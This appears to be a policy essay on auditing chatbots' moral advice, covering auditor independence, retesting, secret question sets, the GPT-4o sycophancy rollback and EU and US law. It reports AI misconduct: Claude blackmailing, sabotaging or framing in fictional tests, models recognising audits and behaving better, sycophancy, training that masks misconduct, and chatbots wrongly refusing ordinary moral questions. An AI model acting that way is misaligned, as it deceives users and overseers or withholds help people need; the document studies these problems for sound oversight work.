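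Mökander and colleagues make a company's management responsible for fixing faults, an auditor for verifying its claims, and a regulator for overseeing both. They would accept a separate department of the same company as the auditor if it is independent of the usual chain of command. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think that such a department is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. The GPT-4o case gives them some support, because OpenAI released the update even though its own testers had noticed that something was wrong. An outside auditor might not have been able to stop the release either, but could have warned the public.

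Brundage has an interest in this conclusion, since he left OpenAI and now runs a non-profit that promotes outside audits. But outside auditors also have conflicts of interest. His team acknowledges that financial auditors who depend on a few large clients have failed badly, as at Enron. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. With so few leading AI companies, a specialist auditor could easily receive more than that from one client, so Brundage and colleagues want the industry to find other ways of paying for audits.

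Providers, auditors and academics also differ in what they can see. A provider can test a version before release, read its hidden instructions and study real conversations. Academics mostly use the public chatbot or the programming interface, and often discover a change only after it has reached users. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had no access beyond these at the end of 2025, and they typically produced one-off "snapshots".

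An auditor could measure flip rates and run both-sides tests and drift tests just by sending questions through the same route as users. They would learn more with early access to new versions, a dated log of changes to the serving layer and an anonymised sample of real questions. Access to the model's internal activity matters only for the much harder task of finding out what produced a verdict.

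Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of a company's safety and security. The lowest takes a few weeks, costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and relies heavily on what the company says. The second takes months, costs $1 million or more and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. It includes checking that the tested system is the one people use, which matters for advice because chatbots often behave differently on the public website. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year and aren't yet feasible. Monitoring moral advice alone should cost much less, since these estimates also cover subjects such as cyberattacks and the theft of models.

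### When to test again and what to publish

An audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want the frequency of each check to match how quickly its subject changes. An auditor might examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

The April update shows why testing on a schedule is not enough. At least some users had it for about five days, so a tester who ran the checks on one random day each month would have had roughly a one in six chance of catching it. Testing after every announced change wouldn't have helped either, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

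For moral advice, sensible triggers for repeating the checks would include a new model, new hidden instructions, a change in how the provider routes questions, and a cluster of similar complaints. The provider would have to report the hidden changes. A small daily test could catch some unreported changes, and an unusual result could trigger the full set of questions. The auditor would still have to decide how large a change matters, and Brundage and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed threshold.

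They also propose that a certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when any of them changes. The published report would state what the auditor examined and left out, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasons for them. A useful conclusion might read: "On 3 June the public chatbot's verdicts on 200 everyday dilemmas matched those from May. We would probably have noticed if another 5% had changed." This is much less impressive than a badge that says "trustworthy", but users can see from it what was checked and when.

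### After a failed test

OpenAI used two remedies in April 2025. New instructions took effect quickly but only reduced the problem, while restoring the old version took longer but removed the update altogether. A provider can restore an old version only if it has kept that version ready to run. Restoring it also brings back its faults, so the auditor should retest it.

Withdrawal makes sense when an update has made advice worse across many topics. If the decline affects only questions about elderly parents, the provider could restrict just that use. It might have the chatbot explain the options without recommending one, or send those questions to an older model. A warning is the easiest remedy to add, but judging by Luettgau's trial, it is probably less effective than the others.

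Agreeing on the response before seeing the results would help. For example, a provider could commit to withdrawing any update that raises the share of quarrels in which the model clears both narrators by ten percentage points or more over the previous version, as long as the increase is too large to be chance. OpenAI had no such rule in April, which made it easier to go ahead with an update on the strength of good user ratings.

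Mökander and colleagues suggest that when a system fails, both its owner and its auditor should lose their licences, so that auditors have a reason not to be too easy on their clients. This would work only if they needed licences to operate. Mökander and Floridi also warn that an audit may reveal a flaw without leading to a correction, because the company has more power than the auditor.

The table compares what exists for moral advice with what these proposals would add.

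| Part of the audit | What exists | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Providers' own tests, including the sycophancy tests OpenAI promised in 2025 | Independent tests of moral advice before each release |
| Tests after release | Academic studies, mostly done once | A standing monitor that repeats the same questions |
| Triggers | Providers and researchers decide for themselves | Agreed triggers and a duty to report hidden changes |
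| Publication | Research papers and providers' reports | A standard report that lapses when the system changes |
| Response to failure | The provider decides | Agreed thresholds, with a penalty for ignoring them |

### Why some questions must stay secret

A standing audit gives providers a reason to do well on its questions. That is good if they improve their advice in general, but they might improve only the answers to questions like those in the test.

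In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a similar finding from Anthropic. They tested how Claude behaves, not how well it advises, by putting it in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and counting how often it did. They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

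Training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, although that score alone would have made the problem look almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much less common.

Training worked better with a different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These examples produced about the same improvement on the original test with less than a twentieth of the data, and the resulting model also did best on the separate audit. This shows that two models can get nearly the same score on a test but differ on a separate audit, depending on how they were trained. The researchers measured only Claude's conduct, so the results don't show that it became a better adviser.

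An auditor can look for this by dividing the questions at random into a public set and a secret set. Suppose a panel finds 95 of a chatbot's answers to 100 public questions acceptable, but only 80 of its answers to 100 secret ones. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

The 15-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The secret questions shouldn't be much harder than the public ones, because the auditor divided them at random. The model has probably learned the public questions, so its 80% score on the secret ones is the better guide to how it will answer new questions.

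The test questions are hard to keep secret because the auditor has to send them to the provider's computers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at the questions, keep them or train on them without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also plant "canary" data, distinctive text that a model is unlikely to reproduce unless it saw the test during training. A system could also recognise a test and behave better during it. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software reduced emissions when it detected an official test. Sending some questions from ordinary accounts, in the careless style of real users, would make an audit harder to recognise.

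Drift tests need the same questions on both dates, but secrecy is easier to keep if the questions change. The auditor could compromise by replacing perhaps a fifth of them each year. Before retiring any, the auditor would put the old and new questions to the same version of the model, so that a change in the questions isn't mistaken for a change in the advice. Publishing the retired questions would let outsiders judge whether they had been fair.

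### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It does not require anyone to check whether a chatbot's advice is good, and knowing that advice comes from an AI doesn't seem to stop people from following it.

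The Act has stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, but the EU has postponed them. For stand-alone systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope reports that the duties begin on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. The delay probably makes little difference to ordinary moral advice. A system that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, but a general chatbot doesn't seem to become high-risk just because someone asks it whether to keep a promise.

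The rules for the most powerful general-purpose models come closer to a standing audit. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how providers can comply with them. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission notes that its safety chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Those that sign agree to:

- monitor a model after its release and test it again at set trigger points;
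- give enough independent evaluators free access to the model and, where available, its reasoning traces;
- avoid training on the evaluators' questions without permission;
- give the EU's AI Office the model's hidden instructions and the principles it should follow;
- restrict or withdraw a model if its risks become unacceptable.

This is most of what an auditor of moral advice would want, but the code applies it to "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The four it names are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to bad advice, but the code defines it as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that carelessly tells a man to break his promise.

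Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, and the code mentions public mental health and unreliable performance as things to consider. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. A provider could reasonably decide that poor advice to that many people is a systemic risk, but the code doesn't require it to.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues found that both laws leave out harms that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, covers companion chatbots. From July 2027, it requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow when a user mentions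 suicide. These reports could reveal a dangerous failure, but they wouldn't show whether a chatbot had started siding with everyone who described a quarrel.

None of these laws specifically requires a provider to monitor the quality of everyday moral advice. Adding such a duty could be risky, because a government that defined good moral advice could impose its own views. A narrower law could avoid most of this danger by requiring providers to report on consistency, sycophancy and drift, without specifying which verdicts are correct.

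### Whether chatbots should decline the hardest questions

Some researchers would prefer chatbots to stop giving verdicts on the hardest moral questions. Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* describes a study in which Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu gave dilemmas to versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude that Kidd now calls outdated. Some were "tragic trade-offs", which force a choice between two values that people regard as sacred, such as workers' safety and the environment. The researchers propose that a chatbot should explain that such a dilemma is morally ambiguous and make no recommendation.

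The models rated these choices as very difficult but put human safety first almost every time. Kidd compares them to a politician who pretends to agonise over a decision and then does the predictable thing. This is a fair warning against taking a model's professed difficulty as a sign of careful thought, but making the same choice every time doesn't prove that the difficulty is fake. A doctor may find it painful to put one patient's safety above another's wishes and still do so every time because she thinks it is right.

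A better reason to withhold a verdict when there is no agreed answer is that it could sway people for reasons unrelated to good judgment. Krügel's experiments suggest that ChatGPT's verdict can sway people in either direction. Withholding it also prevents one model's preference from spreading to millions of people who face similar choices.

When a chatbot withholds advice, the harm falls on people who still have to decide. A woman considering whether to move her father into a care home may have to choose by the end of the week. She may have nobody else to ask, or she may try another chatbot that answers with more confidence and less care. AdviceUK's poll showed that human advice isn't always available.

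A chatbot would also have to recognise which dilemmas are tragic, and even a fairly accurate one would often decline questions it should answer. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 moral questions are tragic, and that the chatbot correctly declines 90% of them but also declines 10% of the rest. It would decline 45 tragic questions and 95 ordinary ones, so about two thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. The true figures could be better or worse, but the small Gemma model in De Kuthy Meurers's study did sometimes declare clear moral cases impossible to resolve.

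A chatbot can withhold a verdict and still be helpful. It could ask the woman what her father wants, whether he has fallen recently and how much care she can provide at home. It could then explain how each choice would probably affect them both, and say that the remaining decision depends on how she weighs his safety against his independence. If he is in immediate danger, the chatbot should say so and tell her to get help. This seems better than a bare refusal or a confident verdict, but an experiment would have to confirm that it helps people decide better.

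How an audit scores refusals will affect which of these a provider chooses. If the auditor leaves refusals out, a provider can improve its results by declining every difficult question. If the auditor counts them all as failures, the provider has a reason to give verdicts where none is justified. The auditor should therefore count refusals separately for clear and tragic cases, and check whether each one helped the person with the decision.
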